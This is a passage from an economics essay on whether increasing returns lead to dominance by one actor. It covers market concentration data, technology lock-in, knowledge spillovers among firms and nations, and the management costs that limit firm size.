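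Even this lead did not carry over to smartphones. As they spread after 2007, developers wrote for the iPhone and Android, and Windows phones never had more than a few per cent of the world market. The network effect that had helped Microsoft in PCs now worked against it. Microsoft has stayed dominant in PCs for decades, but it lost first place if every device that runs apps is counted.

Web search is the clearest case of a leader whose share kept rising. In a 2024 ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company handled 80 per cent of American queries in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020. Google had more user data than its rivals, but it also paid over $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Both contributed to its rising share, and perhaps a better product did too, so the rise doesn't measure the value of the data alone.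 In 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors. Prüfer and Schottmüller recommend such data sharing on the basis of their model of search engines.

### Antitrust as a check

Courts have usually acted late. Standard Oil's market share had been falling for three decades when the court ruled against it in 1911. The US government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, when the personal computer was already on sale. Judge Jackson ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, and an appeals court overturned the order a year later, although it agreed that Microsoft had broken the law.

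State law did more against Standard than the famous federal case. *The Petroleum Industry in Transition* (1980) argues that Texas hastened the growth of Gulf Oil and the Texas Company (later Texaco) by enforcing antitrust and corporation laws that constrained Standard in the new fields. It calls the benefit largely accidental, because the state could do little to monitor the industry. But even a modest restriction gave rivals room to become large because it came while a new market was forming, as the growth law would predict if p is above 1.

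The strength of antitrust law as a check has also varied. Standard Oil bought up rivals in the 1870s with no merger law to stop it, whereas a leader today would need approval. The law on predatory pricing, however, has become more lenient. In 1986 the Supreme Court cited McGee's article to support the view that firms rarely try predatory pricing and succeed even more rarely, and Leslie reports that plaintiffs have since generally lost such cases before trial. What happened to past leaders therefore depended partly on rules that no longer apply.

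### QWERTY and VHS

The economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) began the dispute over whether real markets lock in worse technologies, as Arthur's model allows. Christopher Sholes and his associates arranged the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, partly to stop the typebars from jamming. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to work. If those results were right, the market had kept a clearly worse keyboard for half a century.

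Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy study was unreliable because it had treated the Dvorak and QWERTY typists differently and Dvorak himself was apparently involved. They preferred an experiment that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to recover their old speed on the Dvorak layout. When they kept practising alongside a QWERTY group, the QWERTY typists improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at only a few per cent.

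Suppose a rival keyboard layout is 5 per cent faster than QWERTY and takes 100 hours to learn. A typist would recover those hours after 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work. Retraining would be worthwhile for a young professional typist but pointless for most other people. QWERTY is good evidence that a standard can persist because everyone already uses it, but it gives little reason to think that people lose much as a result.

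VHS is an even weaker example of lock-in to a worse product. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS, and many people remember Betamax as having the better picture. But the first VHS tapes held two hours, enough for most films, while the first Betamax tapes held one. JVC also persuaded more manufacturers to adopt its format. VHS overtook Betamax within a few years, and feedback helped it only after it had taken the lead. Video rental shops then widened the gap by stocking mostly VHS, which completed Betamax's defeat. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

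No single firm took over the market in either case. Many companies made QWERTY typewriters, and many made VHS recorders under licence. A technology can take over a whole market while the firms that sell it keep competing, so lock-in leads to a dominant firm only if somebody owns the standard and keeps it closed.

### A century of rising concentration

Famous cases are a biased sample, since people tend to write about firms that became very large. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics on all American corporations from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 per cent in 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent over the same period. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1 per cent's share of them also rose, from 60 per cent in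 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

| Sector | Top 1% share of assets, 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Much of the rise in concentration in manufacturing came before the 1970s, while most of the rise in services and trade came afterwards. Explanations that start with the internet or with lax antitrust enforcement since the 1980s therefore miss much of the trend. In working-paper versions of the study, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose more in industries that used more technology and had higher fixed costs. They consider the long-run pattern consistent with growing economies of scale.

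These figures fall far short of winner-take-all concentration. There were 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1 per cent was about 58,000 firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends. The data suggest that firms gain an advantage from being fairly large, but much less of one from being the largest.

The rise may not even require that. In Simon's model of proportional growth, if a fraction α of new customers goes to new firms, the top 0.1 per cent of firms hold a fraction 10^(−α) of what the top 1 per cent hold. The actual fraction was 47/70, or 0.67, in 1931, which corresponds to an α of 17 per cent, and 88/97, or 0.91, in 2018, which corresponds to 4 per cent. A long decline in the share of growth going to new firms could therefore produce the whole increase, even if every existing firm grew at the same average rate.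 This is only an illustration, since the model describes a market in a steady state and counts customers instead of assets. But the rate at which Americans start businesses has fallen since the late 1970s, so this is a real possibility.

### Why the boundary of the market matters

Kwon and colleagues measured who owns productive assets, which they warn differs from concentration in the market for any product. David Autor and co-authors came closer to measuring product markets in their 2020 paper on "superstar firms", using census data on several hundred narrower industries. Between 1982 and 2012, the average share of the four largest firms rose from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing, and from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail. Autor's group also linked the trend to the fall in workers' share of income, because sales shifted towards highly profitable firms that spend less of their revenue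 on wages.

National concentration figures can mislead when customers buy locally. In a country of ten equal-sized towns, each with a single shop, every town has an HHI of 10,000, but the national HHI is only 1,000 because each shop has a tenth of national sales. If a chain then opens in all ten towns and takes half the trade in each, shoppers have more choice and the HHI in every town falls to 5,000. Yet the national HHI rises to 2,750, because the chain now has half the country's sales and each local shop has 5 per cent.

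Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors, whose work Akimitsu summarises, found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Lanier Benkard and two co-authors defined markets by which products consumers regard as substitutes, as an antitrust court would, instead of by place. The median HHI in these narrow markets declined between 1994 and 2019, even though concentration rose across broader sectors. They attribute this pattern to efficient firms entering one another's markets, as in the example of the ten towns.

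A concentration index can fall and still be high. Benkard's group classed more than two-fifths of its narrow markets as highly concentrated, a larger fraction than researchers had found with broad industry data. The United States has many product markets with a few strong sellers, but on this evidence most of those sellers have not been pulling further ahead.

The right market boundary depends on the question. If the claim is that a firm can overcharge, the market should include the products and places a customer could switch to. If the claim is that a firm is gaining control of productive resources, the national or even global total makes more sense. A forecast of dominance goes wrong when it combines the trend in one market with the level in another, such as a firm's rising share of national sales with its high share in a few towns.

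### Efficiency or weak competition

Even when the market is defined correctly, a leader may be gaining share because its costs are lower or because competition has weakened. In the first case it should sell more at lower prices, as Ford did until 1921, and in the second it should raise prices and restrict output. Kwon and colleagues found that the industries in which concentration rose most also had faster growth in output, and that profits as a fraction of sales showed no long-run trend. Both findings support the efficiency explanation, although growing demand could also explain the first by attracting large investments.

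Evidence from recent decades is less favourable. Gustavo Grullon and co-authors found that more than three-quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s, with higher profit margins and no gain in efficiency. In *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that rising concentration in the 1990s came with tougher price competition and more productive leading firms. After 2000, it came with higher prices, less investment and slower productivity growth.

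Jan De Loecker and co-authors measured market power by the markup, the percentage by which price exceeds marginal cost. They estimated that the average American markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016, with most of the increase coming from firms whose markups were already highest. A higher markup does not always mean higher profit. Suppose the printer with a set-up cost of $1,000 and a cost of $2 a copy sells 1,000 copies at $4. The markup is 100 per cent and the profit is $1,000. A new press then raises the set-up cost to $2,000 and lowers the cost per copy to $1. At the same price and sales, the profit is still $1,000, but the markup is 300 per cent.

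The size of the increase is also uncertain. Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so De Loecker's group inferred it from how much firms spent on production relative to their sales. If firms move spending from production to software, marketing or management, this method can show a higher markup even when total costs have not changed. Some increase in market power since 1980 is plausible, but the 61 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of how much firms overcharge.

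### How long leading firms stay first

If leading firms pull steadily ahead, they should rarely lose their place, so turnover at the top is a direct test of that claim. Kwon and colleagues cannot run this test, because the tax statistics group firms by size and keep data on individual firms confidential. The share held by the top 0.1 per cent could grow even while the firms in that group changed constantly.

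Some leaders would lose their place by luck alone. If two firms have 60 and 40 per cent of a market and follow Gibrat's law, with the yearly variation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the smaller one is ahead after ten years about one time in three. If large firms are steadier, with a variation of 0.1, the chance falls to a little under one in five. Leaders that are overtaken much less often than this probably have some advantage of size or quality, and those overtaken more often probably have a handicap.

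Few of the largest firms keep their position over long periods. Richard Foster and Sarah Kaplan traced the companies on Forbes's 1917 list of the 100 largest American firms. By 1987, 61 of them no longer existed and only 18 were still among the largest 100. These figures overstate failure, since some of the 61 had merged into other successful firms, and they mix the decline of companies with the decline of whole industries such as railways and steel. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a general tendency for the largest firms to outgrow the rest.

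Leading firms may have become harder to displace recently. Covarrubias and co-authors found them more entrenched after 2000 than before, which fits their evidence of rising barriers to entry, but two decades is a short time compared with the earlier cases. A firm can also stay first without pulling further ahead. GM led the American car market from 1931 into the twenty-first century, and its share was between 40 and 50 per cent for most of that time.

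## Whether rivals share the benefits of scale, and what the history of nations shows

Chevrolet matched Ford's costs in the 1920s partly by learning from Ford. Ford's engineers had worked out how to build cars cheaply, and rivals could hire them. William Knudsen, who had set up assembly plants for Ford, left in 1921, joined General Motors and soon took charge of Chevrolet. When rivals share the benefits of scale like this, increasing returns can speed up everyone's growth without changing anyone's share. Nations provide the longest record of this, having traded with, copied and conquered one another for thousands of years.

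### How growth spreads beyond the firm that grows

Marshall observed that when many firms in one trade settle in the same district, the secrets of the trade are "in the air", and children learn many of them unconsciously. If one man has a new idea, his neighbours adopt it and add ideas of their own. Suppliers move in too, and by serving many small workshops, a supplier can keep a specialised machine busy enough to pay for itself, which no single workshop could do.

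Economists have often read this as Marshall's explanation of how competition survives increasing returns. Hart (2021) argues in *Marshall's External Economies* that this reading fundamentally misunderstands Marshall's aim. The logic holds whatever Marshall intended, since no firm gains a cost advantage if growth in the district lowers every firm's costs by the same amount.

In *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, the American economist Allyn Young (1928) extended the argument from a district to a whole economy. He pointed out that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive one nail. Specialised equipment is worth making only when it serves a large output, but that output need not come from a single firm. The early printers' successors include separate makers of wood pulp, paper, ink, type metal and printing machinery, each serving many printers. Cheaper ink and paper enlarge the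 market for books, which enlarges the market for ink and paper, so growth can lead to more growth while every printing firm stays small. Young considered it a common error to assume that increasing returns always tend towards monopoly.

The weak point in Young's argument is its assumption that firms in most industries stop gaining from growth beyond a certain size. If that is true, specialists will pick up the remaining economies of scale. If it isn't, the largest printer could buy the ink maker and refuse to sell ink to rival printers, much as Standard Oil used its control of pipelines against its rivals. Whether rivals share the benefits of a supplier's scale depends on whether the supplier sells to all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, but it sells them to several competing manufacturers, so no single manufacturer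 gets all the benefit of its economies of scale.

### What spillovers do to shares

A small change to the growth law shows how much sharing it takes to keep one actor from pulling ahead. Suppose two actors have sizes x1 and x2, and each grows faster when either of them is larger:

percentage growth rate of actor 1 = k(x1 + s·x2)

percentage growth rate of actor 2 = k(x2 + s·x1)

Here s is the strength of the spillover. If s is 0, each actor benefits only from its own size, which is the earlier case of p = 2. If s is 1, a rival's size helps an actor as much as its own does.

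The ratio x1/x2 grows at the difference between the two rates. Subtracting the second from the first gives

k(1 − s)(x1 − x2).

When s is 1, this is zero, so the ratio never changes. Growth is still superexponential, because each actor's growth rate is k times their combined size, which rises as they grow. Suppose the actors start at 60 and 40, with k set so that the leader would grow at 10 per cent a year without spillovers.

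| Spillover s | Starting growth rates, leader and rival | Leader's share after it grows tenfold | After it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% and 6.7% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% and 11.7% | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| 0.9 | 16.0% and 15.7% | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 16.7% and 16.7% | 60% | 60% |

Any spillover below 1 delays dominance but doesn't stop it, and the delay can be very long. At a spillover of 0.9, the leader gains only 4 percentage points of share while growing a thousandfold. The leader also grows faster with spillovers, so it may have little reason to prevent them if it cares about its size rather than its share.

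These equations assume that rivals benefit immediately, but copying takes time. If the leader's technology improves by 2 per cent a year, it is 1.5 times as good as that of a rival 20 years behind. If it improves by 10 per cent a year, it is 6.7 times as good. A delay that hardly matters when growth is slow can therefore give the leader a commanding advantage when growth is fast.

On the other hand, copying is often cheaper than discovery. Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in 1981 and found that imitating one cost about 65 per cent as much, on average, as developing it. Copying can therefore let a follower grow faster than the leader. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model of this in 1966. Suppose the leader's technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The follower improves its own by 1 per cent a year through research and also closes 2 per cent of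 the gap each year by copying. When its technology is a quarter as good as the leader's, it improves by 7 per cent a year. As the gap narrows there is less to copy, and the follower settles at two-thirds of the leader's level.

A country that only copies the leader can therefore narrow the gap but never overtake it. To overtake the leader in total output, it needs better research, more investment or more people.

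### Population and technology over a million years

The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known case that human history shows increasing returns. His paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that inventing a technology costs the same however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population of n people improves its technology at a percentage rate of g·n, where g measures how inventive each person is.

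Kremer then assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population expands until income per head is back at subsistence. With technology A and a fixed amount of land, output is A·n^α, so income per head is A·n^(α−1). To keep that constant, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Population therefore grows at a percentage rate of

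g·n/(1 − α),

which is proportional to population itself. In the terms of the growth law, p is 2 for humanity as a whole.

Kremer's population figures broadly agree. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it was about 2 per cent. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead of assuming it, the results corresponded to a p between about 1.9 and 2.4. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, which Kremer attributed to rising incomes, because richer people have fewer children.

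The model fits less well over some long periods. By Kremer's own figures, population rose from 50 to 170 million in the thousand years before the year 1, but only from 170 to 265 million in the thousand years after it. The percentage growth rate fell by more than half, although the model implies it should have risen.

Kremer argued that a country can use inventions from everywhere as long as technology eventually spreads, so he did not conclude that populous countries outgrow small ones. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer because its skills and institutions let it use foreign technology.

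His regional figures support this. In 200 BCE Europe had 26 million people, India 31 million and China 42 million. If each region had grown with p = 2, the same k and no spillovers, India would have had about 104 million people and Europe about 63 million by the time China reached 835 million. China reached that figure in 1975, when India had 775 million and Europe 635 million. China's share of the three regions' combined population fell from 42 to 37 per cent over the period, while the total grew 23-fold. Differences in land, disease and war might have offset a real advantage of size, but if most inventions spread, one would expect stable shares like these.

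### Regions cut off from one another

If sharing kept the regions level, the larger ones should pull ahead when isolated. This could be tested because rising seas at the end of the last ice age, from around 10,000 BCE, flooded the land bridges that joined several parts of the world. Peoples with broadly similar technology were left almost without contact until after 1492. Kremer compared these regions as of about 1500.

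| Region | Land area, million km² | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | none | 0 |

The larger landmasses had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill, so a small population may lose technologies as well as invent fewer of them. The people of Flinders Island, off Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

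Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to size, the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to one in 120.

That is suggestive, but five regions are very few, and they differed in more than size. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond attributed much of Eurasia's lead to its many plants and animals suitable for farming, and to its east-west shape, which let crops spread through similar climates. A larger landmass tends to have more species as well as more people, so this comparison cannot separate Diamond's explanation from Kremer's. Kremer's model also fits the ranking better than the quantities. When set to reproduce the density of the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. Even so, the combination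 of stable shares among connected regions and wide gaps between isolated ones is easier to explain if ideas matter and contact spreads them.

The population figures are doubtful. Most come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that researchers should not treat such figures as data at all. Kremer defended using them because early growth must have been close to zero, so even a large proportional error in it is tiny in absolute terms, and because three other sets of estimates gave similar results. The figures are convincing evidence that growth sped up enormously, but much weaker evidence that it rose in step with population throughout, because a few long eras of steady growth, separated by the agricultural and industrial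 revolutions, would produce similar figures.

### World output as a whole

In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman extended the analysis from population to economic output. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars) to about $74 trillion in 2019.

Roodman explained the acceleration with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

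Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 per cent of the workers, machines and skills, reinvest at the same rate and use the same technology. Their outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, then 2.4 and 1.6, then 21.6 and 14.4. The acceleration comes from technology, which both countries have, so the larger country's share of output stays at 60 per cent.

Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves to such data. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a war could set growth back for centuries, and ran the model thousands of times. The actual path of world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In projections from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman took this as a sign of instability, not a forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding.

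He also fitted the model to the data before each date and tested its predictions against what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. The industrial revolution was therefore a bigger break than the model allows, even with its random shocks. The good overall fit also adds less to Kremer's evidence than it might seem to, because until about 1800 world output is little more than population multiplied by a subsistence income.

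### Britain's lead in the industrial revolution

Britain industrialised first, so it had the best chance of any country to turn an early advantage into dominance. Angus Maddison, a British economic historian, estimated countries' shares of world output, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.

| Country | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
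| United States | 2% | 9% | 19% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Germany | 4% | 7% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Japan | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| China | 33% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 12% |

Britain's share of world output roughly tripled from about 3 per cent in 1700 to 9 per cent in 1870, then started to fall. The American economy became larger than Britain's in the early 1870s, and by about 1900 Americans were also richer per head. Manufacturing was more concentrated than output as a whole. Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 2 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 23 per cent in 1880, but only 14 per cent by 1913. Counting India would raise Britain's share of world output in 1870 to about 21 per cent, although Britain had acquired India by conquest rather than through faster growth.

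Britain's growth rate did not rise with its size. On Maddison's figures, its economy grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1820 to 1870 and 1.9 per cent from 1870 to 1913, when it was on average two and a half times as large. With p = 2 and no spillovers, the rate would have risen to about 5 per cent. Britain pulled ahead because it started growing earlier than other countries, and it lost ground once they started growing too.

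British governments had tried to delay the spread of industrial technology to other countries. Until 1824 the law barred skilled artisans from emigrating, and until 1843 it restricted exports of machinery. Neither measure worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. Near the end of the nineteenth century, Marshall wrote that English mechanics had taught people in almost every part of the world to use and even make English machinery.

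But many countries struggled to use the new methods well. Lant Pritchett estimated that income per head in the richest country was about 9 times that in the poorest in 1870, and about 45 times in 1990. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together raised their share of world output from about 25 per cent in 1820 to 57 per cent in 1950. Spillovers were strong enough to stop Britain from dominating, but for more than a century they mostly benefited a limited group of countries. Schooling, government and colonial rule all affected who could use the new methods. A country gained little from being able to buy machines if it had no engineers to maintain them or its rulers discouraged factories.

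Among the countries that caught up, those that started later did so faster. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 1991*, Britain took 58 years to double its output per person from 1780, the United States 47 years from 1839, and Japan 34 years from 1885. South Korea took 11 years from 1966 and China 10 from 1977. Nelson and Phelps's model implies this pattern, since the latecomers had more to copy. Japan's growth also slowed as it neared the American level, from over 9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 to around 1 per cent after 1990.

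Population then determined much of the change in countries' shares of world output. If every country used the same technology equally well, each country's share of output would tend towards its share of the world's people. By the mid-2010s China's total output, adjusted for living costs, had passed that of the United States, although its output per person was still only about a quarter as high. Catch-up growth therefore doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out, because it can also put a larger country in the lead.

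### How much chip makers learn from one another

National histories show that knowledge spreads, but not how strong the spillover is. Semiconductors allow spillover to be measured more directly, because experience lowers their cost so much. As much as 90 per cent of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and with practice that can fall below 10 per cent.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. They inferred each firm's costs from prices and market shares, then tested how well the firm's own past output and that of its rivals explained the fall in costs. Costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A rival's chip added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own (so s was about 0.3), whether or not the rival was in the same country.

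A spillover of 0.3 can greatly reduce a leader's cost advantage, because a firm usually has many rivals to learn from. Suppose a leader has made 20 million chips and each of eight rivals has made 10 million. If firms learned only from their own output, the leader's costs would be 20 per cent lower than each rival's. With s at 0.3, the leader has the equivalent of 44 million chips of experience (20 + 0.3 × 80) and each rival has 37 million (10 + 0.3 × 90), so the leader's cost advantage shrinks to about 5 per cent.

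Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips clearly helped with the next in only two cases out of seven. When makers moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven new firms entered and five left. A lead that resets every few years cannot build up as the growth law assumes. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied a different type of memory chip and found that learning carried over from each generation to the next. Gruber agreed that firms learn from domestic and foreign rivals alike.

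In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues studied chips for phones and computers, using orders placed between 2004 and 2019 by companies that design chips but pay others to make them. They estimated that costs fell by 22 per cent with each doubling of experience, and that foreign output added about a seventh as much experience as a manufacturer's own. With those figures, the leader in the nine-firm example would have an 11 per cent cost advantage, compared with 22 per cent if manufacturers learned only from their own output.

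Followers gain the most, because they can learn from others' experience before they have any of their own. China began making one type of chip at a lower price than Taiwan and Japan, which had been making it for years. Goldberg and colleagues attribute at least part of the lower price to learning from abroad. They could not rule out that China had subsidised early production, and their data identified each factory's country but not its firm, so the estimate of s is less certain than it looks.

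Even with these spillovers, Taiwan made 56 per cent of the wafers in the sample. This fits the earlier algebra, in which a spillover well below 1 slows concentration without stopping it. Goldberg and colleagues also found that experience with one technology helps a manufacturer with others, which would favour a firm that makes many kinds of chip.

Spillovers also depend on people's decisions. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Countries got this technology through investment, licences, joint research or hiring. South Korea and Taiwan, as American allies, had easier access than China. A leader that closes those channels lowers s and weakens the protection that spillovers give everyone else.

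### Why no state has absorbed the rest

A state can also grow by taking over its neighbours. Larger states have economies of scale, since one army, one currency and one set of laws can serve 10 million people or 100 million. *The Size of Nations* (2003), by Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, argues that these savings have not led to a few enormous countries because the people of a larger country differ more in what they want from government.

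In a simple version of their model, people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1. Each government costs c, and a person's dissatisfaction is a times the distance to the capital, where distance can stand for differences in language or opinion as well as miles. If N equal countries divide the line, with capitals in the middle, the average distance is 1/(4N), and the total cost is

N·c + a/(4N).

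The total cost is lowest when N = √(a/(4c)). If c is 1 and a is 400, the best number is ten countries, at a total cost of 20. A single state would save the cost of nine governments, but its total cost would be 101.

Trade strengthens the case for small countries. Young thought that, after natural resources, the main reason American industry was so productive was the size of its tariff-free domestic market. A small country can reach a market of that size through free trade, as Belgium does, without having to govern it. Alesina and Spolaore counted 74 independent countries in 1948 and 193 in 2001, a period in which trade barriers fell. The end of the European empires had many other causes, so the count only weakly supports the idea that freer trade makes small countries more viable.

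Their model describes the borders people would choose, but armies drew many actual borders. Political scientists have traditionally used the balance of power to explain why many states survive. This is the idea that when one state threatens to dominate, the others combine against it. If the leading state has 40 per cent of all military power and six rivals have 10 per cent each, the six together are stronger. But each would prefer to let the others fight. If the leading state can attack two rivals separately and take over their power, it will have 60 per cent, and the remaining four will be weaker even if they combine.

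Scholars built balance-of-power theory on Europe's history from the sixteenth century to the twentieth, which seems to support it because coalitions defeated Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth tested the theory on eight cases from elsewhere or from earlier times, including Assyria, ancient India, the rise of Rome and China's Warring States, and concluded that much of the conventional wisdom does not survive this evidence. In a journal article the same year, they and several colleagues reported that single states had routinely achieved lasting dominance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), which summarizes a review of four books on the subject, likewise found that only a weak version of the theory could be defended.

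The clearest counterexample is China, where the state of Qin exploited its rivals' quarrels, broke up their alliances and conquered the last of them in 221 BCE. Two decades later, by Kremer's figures, China had about 28 per cent of the world's people. Kaufman and colleagues chose several systems that are famous for ending in an empire, which may exaggerate how often balancing fails, though they also checked their conclusions against a larger set of historical data.

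These conquests were regional. Rome and Qin each absorbed the states around them and stopped at deserts, seas, or peoples who would cost more to subdue than they would pay in taxes. The British Empire, the largest in history, ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people at its height around 1920, and most of it was independent within fifty years. Rival states have often failed to stop a conqueror from taking over its own region, so distance and the difficulty of governing conquered people probably do more to explain why there has never been a world empire than any reliable tendency of weak states to unite.

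## What limits the size of organisations, and whether AI would remove the limit

A company that takes over its rivals then has to manage them. Economists usually cite the rising cost of management to explain why firms stop growing even where scale still lowers the cost of production. Much of that cost comes from people's limits and conflicting interests, so several writers have argued that firms staffed by AI could grow far larger.

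### The costs of buying and of managing

The British economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because buying every step of production on the market is expensive. A buyer has to find suppliers, compare prices, and negotiate and enforce contracts. An employer avoids much of this by telling employees what to do, but managing them also costs money, and Coase thought it cost more with each activity the firm took on. *The Logic of Economic Organization*, by the American economist Oliver Williamson (1988), quotes a version of this argument in which a firm has a role wherever it can organise a transaction for less than the market can. The firm stops growing when the market could organise the next transaction for the same cost or less.

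Suppose a printer spends $120 a week dealing with an outside supplier for each activity it buys in, such as binding or delivery. Managing one activity in-house costs $10 a week, a second costs a further $20, a third $30 and so on. The printer takes on 12 activities and buys in the rest, because a thirteenth would cost $130 to manage. If a new technology halves both kinds of cost, the printer still stops at 12. If it cuts the cost of managing by 90 per cent and the cost of dealing with suppliers by half, the printer expands to 60 activities. If it cuts the cost of managing by half and the cost of dealing with suppliers by 90 per cent, the printer shrinks to two. The effect of AI on the size of firms therefore depends on which cost it lowers by the larger percentage.

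### Why managing gets harder with size

In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson (1967) based a theory of firm size on this kind of distortion in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. Orders pass down through layers of managers and information passes up, and each layer loses or distorts some of it. If a fraction f of an instruction survives each step, f^k survives k steps. For example, if 90 per cent survives each step, 59 per cent survives five steps.

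A simplified version of the model shows how this limits a firm's size. Suppose each manager supervises ten people. A production worker costs $1.20 an hour, including a share of the managers' pay, and makes goods worth $2 an hour if instructions arrive intact. Output falls in proportion to the share of the instructions lost on the way.

| Steps from top to bottom | Production workers | Instructions that arrive | Hourly profit |
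|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | $6 |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | $42 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | $258 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | $1,122 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | −$1,902 |

Each extra layer multiplies the workforce by ten, but only 90 per cent of an instruction survives each step, so output per worker falls by a tenth. The best size is 10,000 workers, because with another layer a worker would no longer cover his cost. If 95 per cent survived each step, the best size would be a billion workers, assuming the firm could still sell everything at the same price. Better communication could therefore make this limit irrelevant without being perfect.

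The model is probably too pessimistic about human firms, because it assumes that nobody lower down corrects a garbled order. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend that assumption in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable even if nothing around it changes. But managers can check results as well as give orders. A sales target can pass through several layers with little loss, and a regional manager who misses it soon finds out.

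Williamson emphasised that firms would lose control in this way even if everyone in them had the same goals. In practice, people's goals differ. A department head may want a bigger budget, and a salesman may promise customers things the factory can't deliver. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but has different aims and knows things the other doesn't. Firms spend heavily on audits, bonuses and supervision to contain it.

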